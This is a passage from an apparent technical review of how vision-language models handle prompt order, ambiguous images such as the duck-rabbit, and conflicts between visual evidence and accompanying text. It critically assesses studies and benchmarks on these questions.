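The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the question-first probabilities for the answer options are from the image-first ones. Each step holds the image-first probabilities fixed as the target, then recalculates them for the next step. The weights are reset after each example. Question-first accuracy rose by 4.1 to 26.1 points across all nine combinations of model and benchmark. InternVL2-8B reached 61.5% on MMStar, almost exactly its original image-first score. Image-first accuracy stayed the same or improved by up to 1.2 points.

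Each update pushes the model towards the answer it gave in the other order, so the recovery does not show that the model now reads the patches or the question better. Copying that answer may not explain the whole recovery, though, because accuracy reached only 43.9% when the target stayed fixed at the original image-first prediction. The success of training layers 18 to 22 also does not confirm that the fault lies there, because training any of the six groups of layers compared, from layers 5–9 to 20–24, recovered more than 25 points.

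Reasoning before answering also helped. On MMStar, the gap was 19.0 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.2 points for the version that writes out its reasoning. The reasoning version can restate the question after the image, which would amount to echoing it, but the paper does not examine whether this explains the smaller gap.

### Moving the image through the prompt

*Where the Image Sits* (Zhang, November 2026) separates the question from the answer options. It places the image at four points in multiple-choice prompts and takes each model's most probable option letter as its answer. Its averages cover seven models and six datasets.

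| Position of the image | Answers that differ from image-first | Accuracy, seven models | Accuracy, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before all the text | – | 70.8% | 77.0% |
| Between the instruction and the question | 4.2% | 70.9% | 77.6% |
| Between the question and the options | 18.5% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| After the options | 41.0% | 52.2% | 73.5% |

When the image comes between the question and the options, the patches can draw on the question, yet Qwen3-VL-8B loses no accuracy. Putting the question before the image is therefore not harmful in itself, at least for this model. The options still follow the image, so their tokens can draw on both the patches and the question. The three models from outside the Qwen family, however, lost an average of 6.4 points of accuracy with this order.

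An image at the end is only about five tokens from the answer position, while an image at the start is 45 to 51 tokens away. Accuracy fell as the image came closer to the answer, so distance from the picture cannot be the problem. Gan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Model*, had also found that models do much worse with images at the end than at the start. In their tests of models that generate their answers, however, models did worst with images in the middle.

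Zhang also replaced the pictures with plain grey ones. On a set of everyday visual questions, moving the grey image from the start to the end changed 18.7% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers, compared with 13.0% for the real pictures. On satellite images, the same move with grey images changed every answer in two models and none in two others. In some models, the position of the image can therefore change the answer even when every patch is plain grey.

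## Ambiguous pictures and where a model settles on one reading

Unlike the pictures discussed so far, a *bistable image* such as the duck-rabbit has two incompatible readings, and people see only one at a time. If a model answers "duck", it has settled on that reading somewhere between the pixels and the answer. A cue that changes the answer may have changed the model's representations of the image patches, which would be contextual modulation, or only how the model uses those representations to answer.

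### A default reading, and a preference for certain words

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) ran an early large test in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*. They collected 29 bistable images and made 121 versions of each by changing its brightness, tint, resolution or orientation. For each picture, they gave twelve models two labels, such as "a duck" and "a rabbit", and recorded which one each model rated as more probable.

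Most models clearly favored one reading of a given picture. For the duck-rabbit, the average probability of "duck" was 61%, and when models described the drawing freely, they mostly mentioned a duck. Changing the brightness, tint or resolution had little effect on most models, but rotating the picture had a large effect.

Wording often mattered more than these changes to the colours. Replacing the labels with synonyms raised the average for the duck from 61% to 81%. Another drawing can be seen as a grimacing face or a beggar. Synonyms raised the average for the face from 26% to 94%, probably because "panhandler", which replaced "beggar", is a rarer word. Changing the introductory phrase, for example from "A photo of" to "I see a", had little effect on the averages but a considerable effect on some models.

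These shifts are weak evidence about how the models represent the pictures. The score is the probability of a string of words, and a rare word gets a low probability whatever the picture shows. Most models still had similar preferences when the strongest tint had turned the picture into a single flat colour. A default reading measured this way is therefore partly a preference for one phrase over another.

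Panagopoulou and colleagues also found that models from the BLIP family were more sensitive to the prompt than LLaVA and Idefics models. They suggest that the prompt influences what BLIP models extract from the picture. This could be true of InstructBLIP, whose query tokens depend on the instruction, but not of the three BLIP-2 models they tested, which compute their query tokens without using the prompt.

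### The trouble with famous drawings

The duck-rabbit drawing is common online, usually with text that explains it. A model might answer "duck" because it has learned what people write about the drawing, without relying much on the shapes in it.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested models with pictures that resemble famous illusions but are not illusions. One was an ordinary duck in the pose of the duck-rabbit. The three models that best recognised the real illusions, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and a Gemini model, also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When the prompt called the picture a visual illusion, they treated nearly all the look-alikes this way.

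A later study with more careful controls, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), altered classic illusions of size, colour and orientation so that the correct answer changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.7% on the originals to 4.5% on the altered versions. On control pictures without the pattern that causes the illusion, the same alterations lowered its accuracy only from 96.6% to 52.2%. About half of the fall on the illusions could therefore reflect a general difficulty in seeing the alterations, and memory of the famous version is a plausible cause of the rest. The Qwen2.5 models' accuracy fell less on the illusions than on the controls, which suggests that these models mostly had trouble seeing the alterations.

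None of those illusions was bistable, but the same problem applies to the duck-rabbit. If a model recognises the drawing, a hint such as "It's Easter" could work by prompting it to recall text about the drawing.

### Making new ambiguous pictures

One solution is to use pictures that did not exist when the model was trained. Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, showed how to make pictures that change their subject when someone turns them. They used a diffusion model, which creates a picture by starting from random noise and repeatedly removing some of the noise it estimates, guided by a text prompt. To make a picture that is a duck upright and a rabbit after a quarter-turn, the method estimates the noise in both orientations and averages the results:

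ε̃ = ½ [ε(x, "duck") + R⁻¹ ε(Rx, "rabbit")]

Here x is the unfinished picture, R rotates it by 90 degrees, R⁻¹ rotates it back, and ε is the model's estimate of the noise. Rotation only moves pixels, so the rotated picture still contains the kind of noise the model learned to remove. After many steps, the picture fits a different prompt in each orientation.

A good visual anagram shows a different animal in each of two orientations and hides the other one. Geng and colleagues score their pictures partly on how well the other animal is hidden. Each view is therefore meant to have only one reading, so an experimenter who wants an ambiguous picture has to rotate it to an angle between the two.

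Another kind of anagram rearranges the pieces of a picture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures from the same sixteen square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network can recognise both only by using the arrangement. One version of the encoder SigLIP recognised both objects in 78% of pairs, while an encoder of the same size, with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, did so in 24%.

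They then limited how far each patch could attend in the encoder DINOv2. The score dropped sharply when patches in the middle layers could attend only to others within one or two patches, but it hardly changed when only those near neighbours were blocked. How the model reads such a picture therefore depends on information that distant patches exchange inside the vision encoder, before any language model is involved. The researchers measured the token that summarises the whole image, so their result does not show how much the vector for an individual piece differed between the wolf and the elephant.

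A picture can also be ambiguous without being turned. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated 300 pictures by blending the text vectors for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions. People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" near the middle of the range. Most of the eight image classifiers switched more abruptly, and at a point where people still tended to report a duck. The study did not test models that take a text prompt, but its pictures would suit a test of verbal cues because they come with human judgements.

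### What shifts the report

In a September 2026 study, Takatsuki and colleagues used both the famous duck-rabbit drawing and new visual anagrams. They generated 100 candidate anagrams and kept the 50 that a separate model could name correctly in both orientations. For each model tested, they then looked for the angle at which "duck" and "rabbit" were equally probable, and found one for 37 to 44 of the 50 pictures, depending on the model.

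The new pictures reduce the risk of memorisation but do not remove it. Ullman's plain duck was also new, but it looked enough like the duck-rabbit to mislead several models. None of the models in this study identified even the famous drawing as an illusion when asked for a general description, which is some evidence against memorisation.

The main experiments used five LLaVA models. The prompt asked for a list of every animal in the image. The researchers began the answer with "I see a" and measured the probabilities of the next token. They examined *modulability*, which means that changes to the picture or the text can shift the reported reading, and *exclusivity*, which means that a report names only one of the two readings.

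All five models favoured the duck in the upright drawing, but turning it slightly made the rabbit more probable than the duck. The preferred reading of most of the anagrams also switched at some angle. Rotation caused no such reversal in control pictures with a duck and a rabbit side by side.

The researchers also moved a red circle 48 pixels across over the famous drawing. "Rabbit" became more probable when the circle was near the rabbit's mouth, and "duck" when it was near the duck's beak. A map of these effects resembled one of where people look when they see each animal. But all five LLaVA models share the same type of vision encoder, which is known to respond to red circles as pointers. The pattern was less consistent among four models from other families, and it matched the human map poorly in Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP.

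Verbal cues also influenced the reading, and the hint about the first letter generally had a stronger effect than hints about meaning, such as "It's terrestrial" or "It's Easter". But in SmolVLM, no letter hint changed the probability of a rabbit by more than 0.01, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.4 in the other models.

Negating the cues gave mixed results. "It's not avian" often moved the answer in the opposite direction from "It's avian", but "It doesn't start with 'd'" had little effect, and "It's not Easter" still favoured the rabbit. At least some cues therefore seem to influence the answer through word associations, regardless of the sentence's meaning.

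### The picture limits the cue

To check whether a cue makes the model name the suggested animal regardless of the picture, Takatsuki and colleagues gave the same cues with pictures that clearly showed only the other animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the letter cues raised the probability of the suggested animal to 0.23–0.43 on ambiguous pictures, but only to 0.03–0.05 on the clear ones.

The cue still affected the choice of words. When the picture clearly showed a rabbit and the cue was that the answer starts with "d", probability moved from "rabbit" mainly to "deer", "dog" and "donkey", so the cue restricted the first letter without making the model answer "duck".

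This limit can occur even if the cue does not change how the model interprets the picture, because adding a fixed amount to one option's score changes its probability much more when the two scores are close than when they are far apart. In an invented example with only two options, an ambiguous picture gives "bird" a score of 5 and "rabbit" a score of 4, and the cue adds 2 to "rabbit" for any picture. The cue raises the probability of "rabbit" from 27% to 73%. For a clear picture of a duck, the scores might be 8 for "bird" and 1 for "rabbit", and the same cue would raise the probability of "rabbit" only from 0.1% to 0.7%.

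### Why the models name one animal

To measure exclusivity, the researchers followed the eight most probable continuations of "I see a" and calculated one total probability for those that named one animal and another for those that named several. They also asked the models separately how many objects were in the image. The table shows results for two of the models, with the anagrams at the angle where both animals are equally probable. Raven-Bear is a drawing in which the dark shape and the background form different animals.

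| Picture | LLaVA-1.5-7B: answers "1" | LLaVA-1.5-7B: names one animal | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B: answers "1" | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B: names one animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Anagrams | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Raven-Bear | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Duck beside rabbit | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The last row shows that the models can list two animals when the picture contains two, so a general habit of naming only one does not explain their reports on the ambiguous pictures. Raven-Bear is the most informative case because the models disagree about it. The two models that most often counted one object always named only one animal, while the other three often named both.

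This resembles human reports of the duck-rabbit, but there is a simpler explanation than competition between two readings. The drawing contains one head, so "a duck and a rabbit" would be a wrong description, and a model that detects one object would be expected to name one animal. Human viewers switch between readings as they keep looking. These models encode the picture once, so a different answer to a repeated question would not be the same kind of switch, as Takatsuki and colleagues point out.

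In some models, the text can partly override the tendency to name one animal. After the statement "There are two animals", the two LLaVA-1.5 models gave 37% to 56% of the probability to answers that named several animals. Qwen2-VL, SmolVLM and IDEFICS2 hardly changed.

The researchers tested the link with counting inside the model by inserting single patch vectors from the pictures with two animals into the run with the ambiguous picture. For each patch, they measured how much the insertion favoured "2" over "1" when the question was about the number of objects, and how much it favoured "and" over a full stop after the first animal. A few patches strongly increased both preferences.

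This supports a shared basis for counting and listing, but it does not show that the count causes the listing. A patch from a picture with two animals may contain information about a second animal, which would make both "2" and "and" more likely. Most of the influential patches did not decode to "bird" or "rabbit", which is evidence against this explanation, though the decoding could have missed some of the information. In one model, another group of patches affected "and" but had little effect on the count, so counting cannot fully explain the listing.

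### Bird patches and rabbit patches

Takatsuki and colleagues looked for the two readings inside LLaVA-1.5-7B when it was given the neutral prompt. They applied the logit lens to each patch at every layer and recorded the highest probability for "bird" or "rabbit". If that probability exceeded 0.1, they labelled the patch with that word. Some parts of the duck-rabbit had bird patches and others had rabbit patches, so both readings were present in the same run.

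The logit lens can show words that the model does not use, so the researchers also set the vectors of the labelled patches to zero. Zeroing the patches for one animal reduced the probability of that animal's name to almost nothing. This is the study's best evidence that the two groups of patches affect the answer. Zeroing the same number of other patches would show how much of the drop comes from losing any part of the drawing.

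The researchers also measured each layer's direct contribution to the scores of the two words. Both scores rose sharply from about layer 20 of the model's 32 layers and kept competing through the last layer. Between layers 20 and 26, much of the contribution came from attention to image patches. The attention heads that most favoured "bird" concentrated on different parts of the drawing from those that most favoured "rabbit".

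Turning the drawing or moving the red circle changed the balance between bird and rabbit patches. The number of bird patches minus the number of rabbit patches broadly followed the difference between the two words' scores. This is a correlation, but together with the removal experiment it suggests that changes to the picture affect the scores through the patches.

Only some of this could count as contextual modulation. Rotation changes the pixels in almost every patch that contains part of the animal, so the input to those patches is different. The red circle leaves most patches untouched. If an untouched patch changed from "bird" to "rabbit" when the circle was added, the rest of the picture would have changed that patch's representation. The study counts patches over the whole picture, so it does not show whether this happened. Recounting the same runs without the patches that the circle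 crosses could show it.

### What a verbal cue changes

The researchers expected verbal cues to work through attention. A cue such as "It starts with 'r'" might change the query at the answer position so that it matches the keys of the rabbit patches better. The patch representations would stay the same, but the model would take more information from the rabbit patches and less from others.

They tested this with pairs of prompts that differed only in the letter, such as "It starts with 'd'" and "It starts with 'x'". To trace the hint's effect, they first replaced the hidden states from one run with those from the other, layer by layer. The effect moved from the hint's tokens to the answer position mainly in layers 15 to 20. This was just before the layers in which attention to the picture contributes most, early enough that the hint could redirect that attention.

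But replacing only the queries that text positions use to attend to the patches accounted for about 3% of the cue's total effect. The other 97% must come from elsewhere in the processing of the text. This fits the invented example above, in which the cue adds to a word's score without changing the evidence from the picture.

The analysis covers three of the five LLaVA models, and the examples in the paper are letter hints. A hint about a first letter concerns the word more than the animal, so it probably doesn't act mainly by selecting parts of the picture. A hint like "It's terrestrial" describes the animal, so it could depend more on attention to the patches. Reporting the share separately for hints about meaning would show whether they do.

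The conclusion also depends on whether the picture or the text comes first in the prompt. Takatsuki and colleagues do not state the order, but LLaVA's usual format puts the picture first. In that order, the causal mask guarantees that each patch's hidden states are the same under every cue. If the text had come first, the cue could also have changed the patches' keys and values, which replacing the queries would not have tested. Comparing the patch vectors under two cues would be a simple way to check the order.

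InstructBLIP, which the researchers included in their behavioural tests, is an exception regardless of the order of the image and hint, because a hint could change its query tokens before they reach the language model. The LLaVA results therefore do not show that hints affect InstructBLIP's answers only through the read-out.

### Features for both readings in the vision encoder

Agate looked for the two readings earlier in the model, in the output of the vision encoder. The study began with 3,320 captions that LLaVA-1.6 wrote for 83 bistable images. With neutral prompts such as "What is in this image?", the model had a clear default reading for 38 of the images. For another ten, it almost always avoided choosing, for example by describing a wireframe cube without saying whether the view was from above or below. When the prompt asked which reading was right, the model chose one for all ten.

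The encoder receives only pixels, so it cannot have contributed to this difference between the prompts. The contrast shows that a model may be able to give a reading even when its caption doesn't include one.

Agate then trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the patch vectors that LLaVA's language model receives. For each type of picture, the study used clear examples of both readings, such as ordinary ducks and rabbits, to select fifteen features that respond to one and fifteen that respond to the other. It counted a reading as present in an ambiguous picture if the average activation of its fifteen features exceeded a threshold. Both readings were present in 50 of 69 ambiguous pictures.

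This number is less impressive than it looks because the threshold for the rabbit features was their median activation in clear pictures of ducks. The rabbit features would therefore exceed it in about half of those pictures. The duck features would normally exceed their own threshold there too, so the method would find both readings in about half of the clear duck pictures.

| Type of picture | Both readings counted as present |
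|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 |
| Young or old woman | 7 of 8 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 |
| Faces or vase | 7 of 16 |
| Schroeder stairs | 1 of 4 |

The overall share is 72%, but the duck-rabbits and Necker cubes account for most of the excess over one half. In the other four groups combined, the share is 25 of 43, or 58%.

The result for the duck-rabbit is stronger. If each picture had an even chance of passing, all twelve would pass about once in 4,000 attempts. But the pictures are versions of one drawing, so they are not independent tests. The clear examples were mostly generated pictures of ducks and rabbits in ponds and fields, and a line drawing may activate the features differently for reasons unrelated to its subject. A fairer threshold would be set using line drawings of unambiguous ducks and rabbits, and be high enough that few of the ducks counted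 as rabbits.

The autoencoder also adds some uncertainty. It reproduced 93% of the variation in the patch vectors of validation pictures from a web collection but may do worse on old line drawings. Agate had rejected an existing autoencoder partly because it reproduced the bistable images poorly.

### What steering can and cannot show

Agate tested whether the features affect captions by adding the average direction of the fifteen features for one reading to all the patches, at six strengths. Steering towards the rabbit increased rabbit captions from two of twelve at the weakest setting to four at the strongest. For pictures with a hidden face, steering towards the face increased the share of face captions from 30% to 60%. Steering in the other direction ended at 50%, the same share as without steering.

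Adding the vector, in either direction and at any strength, never produced a caption that described the woman as young or old for any of the seven pictures that can be seen either way. The captions did mention hair, a hat or the lighting more, so the vector reached the language model. Agate concludes that the model settles on a reading after the vision encoder.

That conclusion is probably right for captions that depend on the prompt, but the failed steering only weakly supports it. The prompt for these captions included no question about age, and "a woman" is an adequate description of a young woman or an old one. The duck-rabbit is different because a natural description has to name some animal. A better test would be to steer the pictures while asking the model whether the woman is young or old. If the answers followed the steering, that would show that the model can use the age information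 in the patches and that the earlier captions had left it out.

The steering results also call for caution because each successful case involves only a few captions, and Agate did not steer with random features to check how often any disturbance of that size changes a caption. The paper calls the young-old pictures evenly balanced under a forced choice, but in its results only the three Necker cubes are classified that way. Answers for the young-old pictures among the ten clearly favoured one reading. Agate did not steer the Necker cubes, so the contrast it claims between types of picture is based on the wrong examples.

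The two studies support a limited account of how LLaVA handles the duck-rabbit when the picture comes before the text. In this account, the image patches hold evidence for both animals at once, a verbal cue leaves that evidence unchanged, and the model settles on one animal while it processes the text. Most of the support comes from the causal mask and the experiments of Takatsuki and colleagues, because the threshold and the missing controls limit what the sparse autoencoder results can add. The account does not cover cues that come before the picture, because the prompt order used here made it impossible for the cue to change the patches.

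### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have put a cue before an ambiguous picture and measured how it changes the model's representations of the image patches, but existing methods could be combined to do this. The anagrams from Takatsuki and colleagues could be used in the prompts from Abhinandan and colleagues, which differ only in the order of their parts. Qwen2.5-VL would be a good model to test because Song and colleagues have already shown that putting a question before an image changes the model's representations of the patches.

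The cues should hint at an animal without naming it, so that a trace of the word "rabbit" cannot pass for a change in how the picture is represented. "It's terrestrial" and "It's avian" would do, along with a neutral sentence of the same length. For each text and picture, we would average over the animal's patches to get

D(text, picture) = mean of (h · V_rabbit − h · V_duck)

where the two directions come from clear pictures with no text before them. The effect of a cue is D with the cue minus D with the neutral sentence. With the picture first, this must be zero. With the cue first, a positive value for "It's terrestrial" would mean that the patches had moved towards the rabbit.

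Repeating the measurement on a clear duck, a clear rabbit and a teapot would show whether the shift depends on ambiguity. If the cue shifts the representations of all four pictures equally, it has probably added general information about land animals to every patch. A larger shift in the ambiguous picture would suggest that the cue changed the relative weight of the evidence for each animal. The angle at which an anagram is most ambiguous may differ between the two prompt orders, so each order needs its own measurement.

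Even if the cue clearly shifts the patch representations, that shift might not be what changes the answer, because later text can also attend to the cue directly. Attention knockout would separate these two routes. One run would block all the text after the picture from attending to the cue, and a second would block only the patches from attending to it. If the answer followed the cue only in the second run, the cue would be acting through the later text's direct attention to it, even though it was in a position to change the patches.

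## Telling reinterpretation apart from bias and from deference to the text

Most studies of ambiguous input record only the model's answer. A changed answer is weak evidence that the model has interpreted the picture differently, because several other processes can also change the answer.

*CODIS* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a photograph of a staircase that doesn't reveal whether the photographer was going up or down. A note that places the greenery in the picture above or below the photographer settles the question. If a model answers "down" without a note and "up" when the note places the greenery above, there are at least four possible explanations.

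The model may have used the note to choose between two readings that the picture supports, which we call *selection*. If so, its answer should follow whichever note it is given when the picture is ambiguous, but should not follow a note that contradicts a clear photograph. The patch representations should hold evidence compatible with both readings. A note placed before the picture may shift them towards one reading, which would be contextual modulation. In a causal model, a note placed after the picture cannot change them, so the choice happens in the read-out.

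Another possibility is a *default*, an answer the model tends to give regardless of the evidence. A model with a default of "up" would answer "up" after either note, even if the patches favoured "down" or neither direction. A default can still produce a changed answer, for example if the model gives no definite answer until the prompt requires a choice.

If the photograph is famous, the model may *recall* what people have written about it. It would then repeat the usual caption even for a copy edited to clearly show the opposite direction, although the patches would contain the edit.

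Finally, the model may repeat what the text suggests, which is *deference*. It would answer "up" even if the photograph clearly showed a descent, and probably also if the picture were blank. The patches could still contain good evidence for "down" that the model doesn't use in its answer.

### One input, several contexts

CODIS tests whether models can use context to resolve ambiguity. Its 706 queries about 216 images are arranged in pairs that share an image and question but have different context notes. A model gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right, so it can't earn credit by giving the same default answer each time. For example, a model that always answers "up" would get half the staircase queries right but none of the pairs.

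*MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) mostly reverses the arrangement, combining one ambiguous sentence with several pictures. "The chicken is ready to eat", for instance, means that the chicken is about to eat if the picture shows a live chicken, and that it can be eaten if the picture shows a cooked one. Here the picture is the context, so any change in representation would be in the words. Of the 1,278 queries, 372 instead combine an ambiguous sentence with an ambiguous picture. The queries form 501 groups, and the main score again requires every answer in a group to be right.

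*TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds sound. Each of its 327 queries combines a text, an image and an audio clip. Together the three inputs allow only one answer, and any two of them are meant to leave at least two answers open. The queries form 86 groups, and usually only one of the three inputs changes within a group. The main score requires every answer in a group to be right.

We can compare these group scores with what ordinary, independent mistakes would produce. If a model answers a fraction q of single queries correctly, it should then get about qᵏ of the groups of size k right. The last column of the table gives this estimate, using the average group size for MUCAR and TRIAD.

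| Test | Who answered | Single answers right | Whole groups right | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODIS | Humans | 87.7% | 86.2% | 77% |
| CODIS | GPT-4V | 56.9% | 32.3% | 32% |
| CODIS | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.5% | 9.1% | 23% |
| CODIS | GPT-4o, tested later by Wang and colleagues | 59.5% | 36.3% | 35% |
| MUCAR | GPT-4o | 60.1% | 35.0% | about 27% |
| MUCAR | InternVL2.5-8B, the best score | 63.3% | 37.3% | about 31% |
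| TRIAD | Humans | 95.1% | 91.6% | about 83% |
| TRIAD | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best score | 90.4% | 71.2% | about 68% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B scored far below the expected value on CODIS. It got exactly one answer right in 77% of the pairs, as we would expect if it often gave the same answer regardless of the note. GPT-4V's pair score matches what independent errors would produce, so it gives no sign that the model generally defaults to one answer per pair. Kang and colleagues attribute the gap between Gemini's two TRIAD scores to an unstable interpretation of the scene, but independent errors would produce a gap of about the same size.

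A correct pair is not evidence of reinterpretation either. In one CODIS example, a photograph shows falling leaves, and one note places it in Australia and the other in America. The model must say whether it was taken in the first or second half of the year. A model could represent the leaves identically in both cases and answer correctly by combining "autumn" with a fact about the hemispheres. CODIS also cannot detect deference to the text, because its notes are always true and a model that accepts every note is not penalized for it.

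Removing parts of the input shows how much a model relies on shortcuts. Given only TRIAD's text, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 85.7% of the queries correctly and got every answer right in 42.6% of the groups, compared with 41.8% and 18.2% for humans. If the text, question and options were the same throughout a group, the model would give the same answer each time and could not get the whole group right, so the wording must have differed within many groups and helped reveal the answers. When the researchers hid the answer options, Gemini's group score fell from 71.2% to 4.6%, while the human score fell only to 79.2%. Much of Gemini's success evidently depended on choosing from a short list of answers.

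Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on a version of MUCAR with added distractor options. Without the picture, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on single queries fell from 63.8% to zero. Random guessing would have scored higher, so the model probably chose a noncommittal option or gave no valid answer. This is at least evidence that, with the picture, it wasn't answering from the text alone.

### A default that differs from the patches

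Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, compared models' answers with their patch representations. They used an image generator to make pictures of people working in 15 occupations, with faces hidden or featureless so that nothing in the picture revealed the person's gender. They tested four open models on 60 pictures per occupation.

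When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models almost always used neutral wording, while the fourth, LLaVA, sometimes mentioned a gender, usually male. When asked to guess "male" or "female", all four models answered "male" for 88–97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women. Makeup artists were the only occupation for which all four mostly answered "female", though three of them also did so for nurses.

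If the picture comes before the question, as it usually does in these models, the patch representations are the same for both questions. The switch from "the person" to "male" must then come from the read-out.

To measure gender associations in the patches, the researchers used the LatentLens method to compare each patch vector with 21 female and 21 male words, such as "mother" and "father". For patch t after layer ℓ, they found the 20 nearest words and calculated

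s(t, ℓ) = (number of female words − number of male words) / 20

They then averaged the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction. Scores for firefighters and construction workers leaned male throughout the network. Scores for nurses and makeup artists leaned female but declined somewhat towards the end. Scores for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply, and the models mostly answered "male". Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers filter out female associations but let male ones through.

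A simpler possibility is that the late layers shift every patch towards the male words by a similar amount, which would strengthen male-leaning scores and weaken female-leaning ones. Researchers could test for this by scoring, at every layer, pictures that contain no people. The researchers scored ten such pictures and found an average near zero, but that single average does not show how the baseline changes with depth. The sharp drop at the final layer also comes too late to affect the answer.

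The score measures associations, so a female-leaning score for a picture of a florist does not mean that the model represents the florist as a woman. The patches showing flowers could produce the same score. In another test, changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female-leaning score. The increase could come from the pink patches themselves, so the test does not show that the clothing changed the representation of the rest of the figure.

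The interventions are stronger evidence. In Qwen2-VL, removing a gender direction from all the patches at layer 16 reduced the share of nurses labelled female from 65% to 30%, but the test used only 20 pictures and did not compare this with removing a random direction. In a separate test on three occupations that the model usually labelled male, adding a female direction in the middle layers raised "female" answers from about 22% to 100%. Adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. Gender information in the patches can therefore change the answer, but at its normal strength it often isn't enough to overcome the default.

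### The same fact in a picture and in a sentence

The pictures in the gender study did not show the person's gender, so no answer was correct. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures that contradict general knowledge, such as a watermelon with a red rind. For each of the 3,049 pictures, they also wrote a sentence stating the same unusual fact. They tested the model on each example under two instructions, one to use only the evidence and one to ignore it and answer from general knowledge, and gave credit only if the model followed both.

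Six models averaged 14.7% on pictures and 43.4% on sentences. Almost the whole difference came from the instruction to use the evidence.

| Instruction | Evidence in a picture | Evidence in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Use the evidence | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Ignore the evidence | 68.9% | 69.5% |

The models were therefore about as good at ignoring a picture as at ignoring a sentence, but much better at using a sentence than a picture. That advantage reflects more than deference to the text, because the sentence states the fact outright, whereas the model has to extract it from the picture.

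Poor vision does not seem to explain the result, at least for simple properties. Li and colleagues trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from the patch vectors in the last layer of three models. They trained it only on ordinary pictures, so it could not have learned to add unusual features. They tested it on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The models almost never counted these legs correctly, but the reconstructions had the unusual number in 93–98% of cases. The patch vectors therefore still contained this information, though perhaps in a form that the models could not use.

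The researchers used activation patching to find where the models weigh the picture against general knowledge. They first fine-tuned the models on the task, because the original models followed both instructions too rarely for this test. They then took the attention output at the last token under one instruction and inserted it into a run with the other. The answer depended on a limited band of layers in the middle to upper part of each network. The widest band, in Qwen3.5-4B, ran from layer 10 to layer 21.

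The patching replaced only states at the last token, so it tested the read-out and cannot show whether the instruction also changed the representations of the image patches. The researchers next learned a single direction at the last token and used it to steer the original models, with no instruction in the prompt. The average score rose from 14.7% to 37.7%, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. Changing the read-out alone can therefore change whether an answer follows the picture or the model's prior knowledge.

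### False text and the limits of deference

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) studied what they call contextual sycophancy, in which accompanying text overrides the evidence in a picture. Half of their 998 cases use pictures of scenes that defy common sense, and the other half use ordinary photographs. They paired each picture with true, false and irrelevant sentences.

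GPT-5.1 correctly answered 26.3% of the questions about the strange pictures when it saw only the picture and the question. With a false sentence added, its accuracy fell to 7.9%, and 92.0% of its answers agreed with the sentence. The false sentences supported the answer that common sense would suggest, and the model was usually wrong even without them. Many of the answers that agreed with the text could therefore reflect a bias toward the common-sense answer rather than deference to the text.

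The other five models did better with the false sentence than with the picture alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved most, from 8.6% to 52.3%. The prompts with a sentence also told the models to prioritize the picture, which may explain part of the gain. A true sentence lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy to 17.8%. This is hard to explain as deference, since repeating an accurate description should have helped.

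Lai and Huang then split the task into two steps. The model first described the relevant part of the picture, and a second call used that description and the sentence to answer the question. GPT-5.1 scored 63.7% when the false sentence was present in both steps and 84.2% when it was present only in the second, so the sentence had changed the description in ways that lowered the score. Kimi-K2.5 showed the opposite effect, scoring 64.0% and 58.8% respectively. But a description is also an output, so the sentence may have changed only how the models reported the picture and not how they represented the patches.

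The size of the effect also depends on which model writes the false text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original false sentences. When the researchers replaced them with sentences by GPT-4o for 100 of the strange pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% in a single step. The 7.9% figure therefore describes the model's response to only one style of false text.

### Recall of well-known images

To separate recall from difficulty in seeing, Sun and colleagues compared the drop in accuracy on their altered illusions with the drop on the matching controls, which lack the pattern that causes the illusion:

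R = (drop on the illusions) / (drop on the controls)

The formula uses the absolute values of the drops. If the alteration is simply hard to see, both drops should be similar and R should be about 1. A much higher value suggests that the familiar pattern prevents the model from responding to the change. GPT-5 had an R of 1.97, Claude Opus 4.1 had 1.01, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B had 0.13. The low value for Qwen partly reflects its poor accuracy on the original illusions, which left little room for a drop.

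Text can greatly change these answers. When the researchers told models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only what was visible, GPT-5's accuracy on altered versions of size illusions rose from 2.0% to 66.0%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 98.3% to 14.0%. The researchers conclude that the instruction switches the model from relying on memory to analyzing the image.

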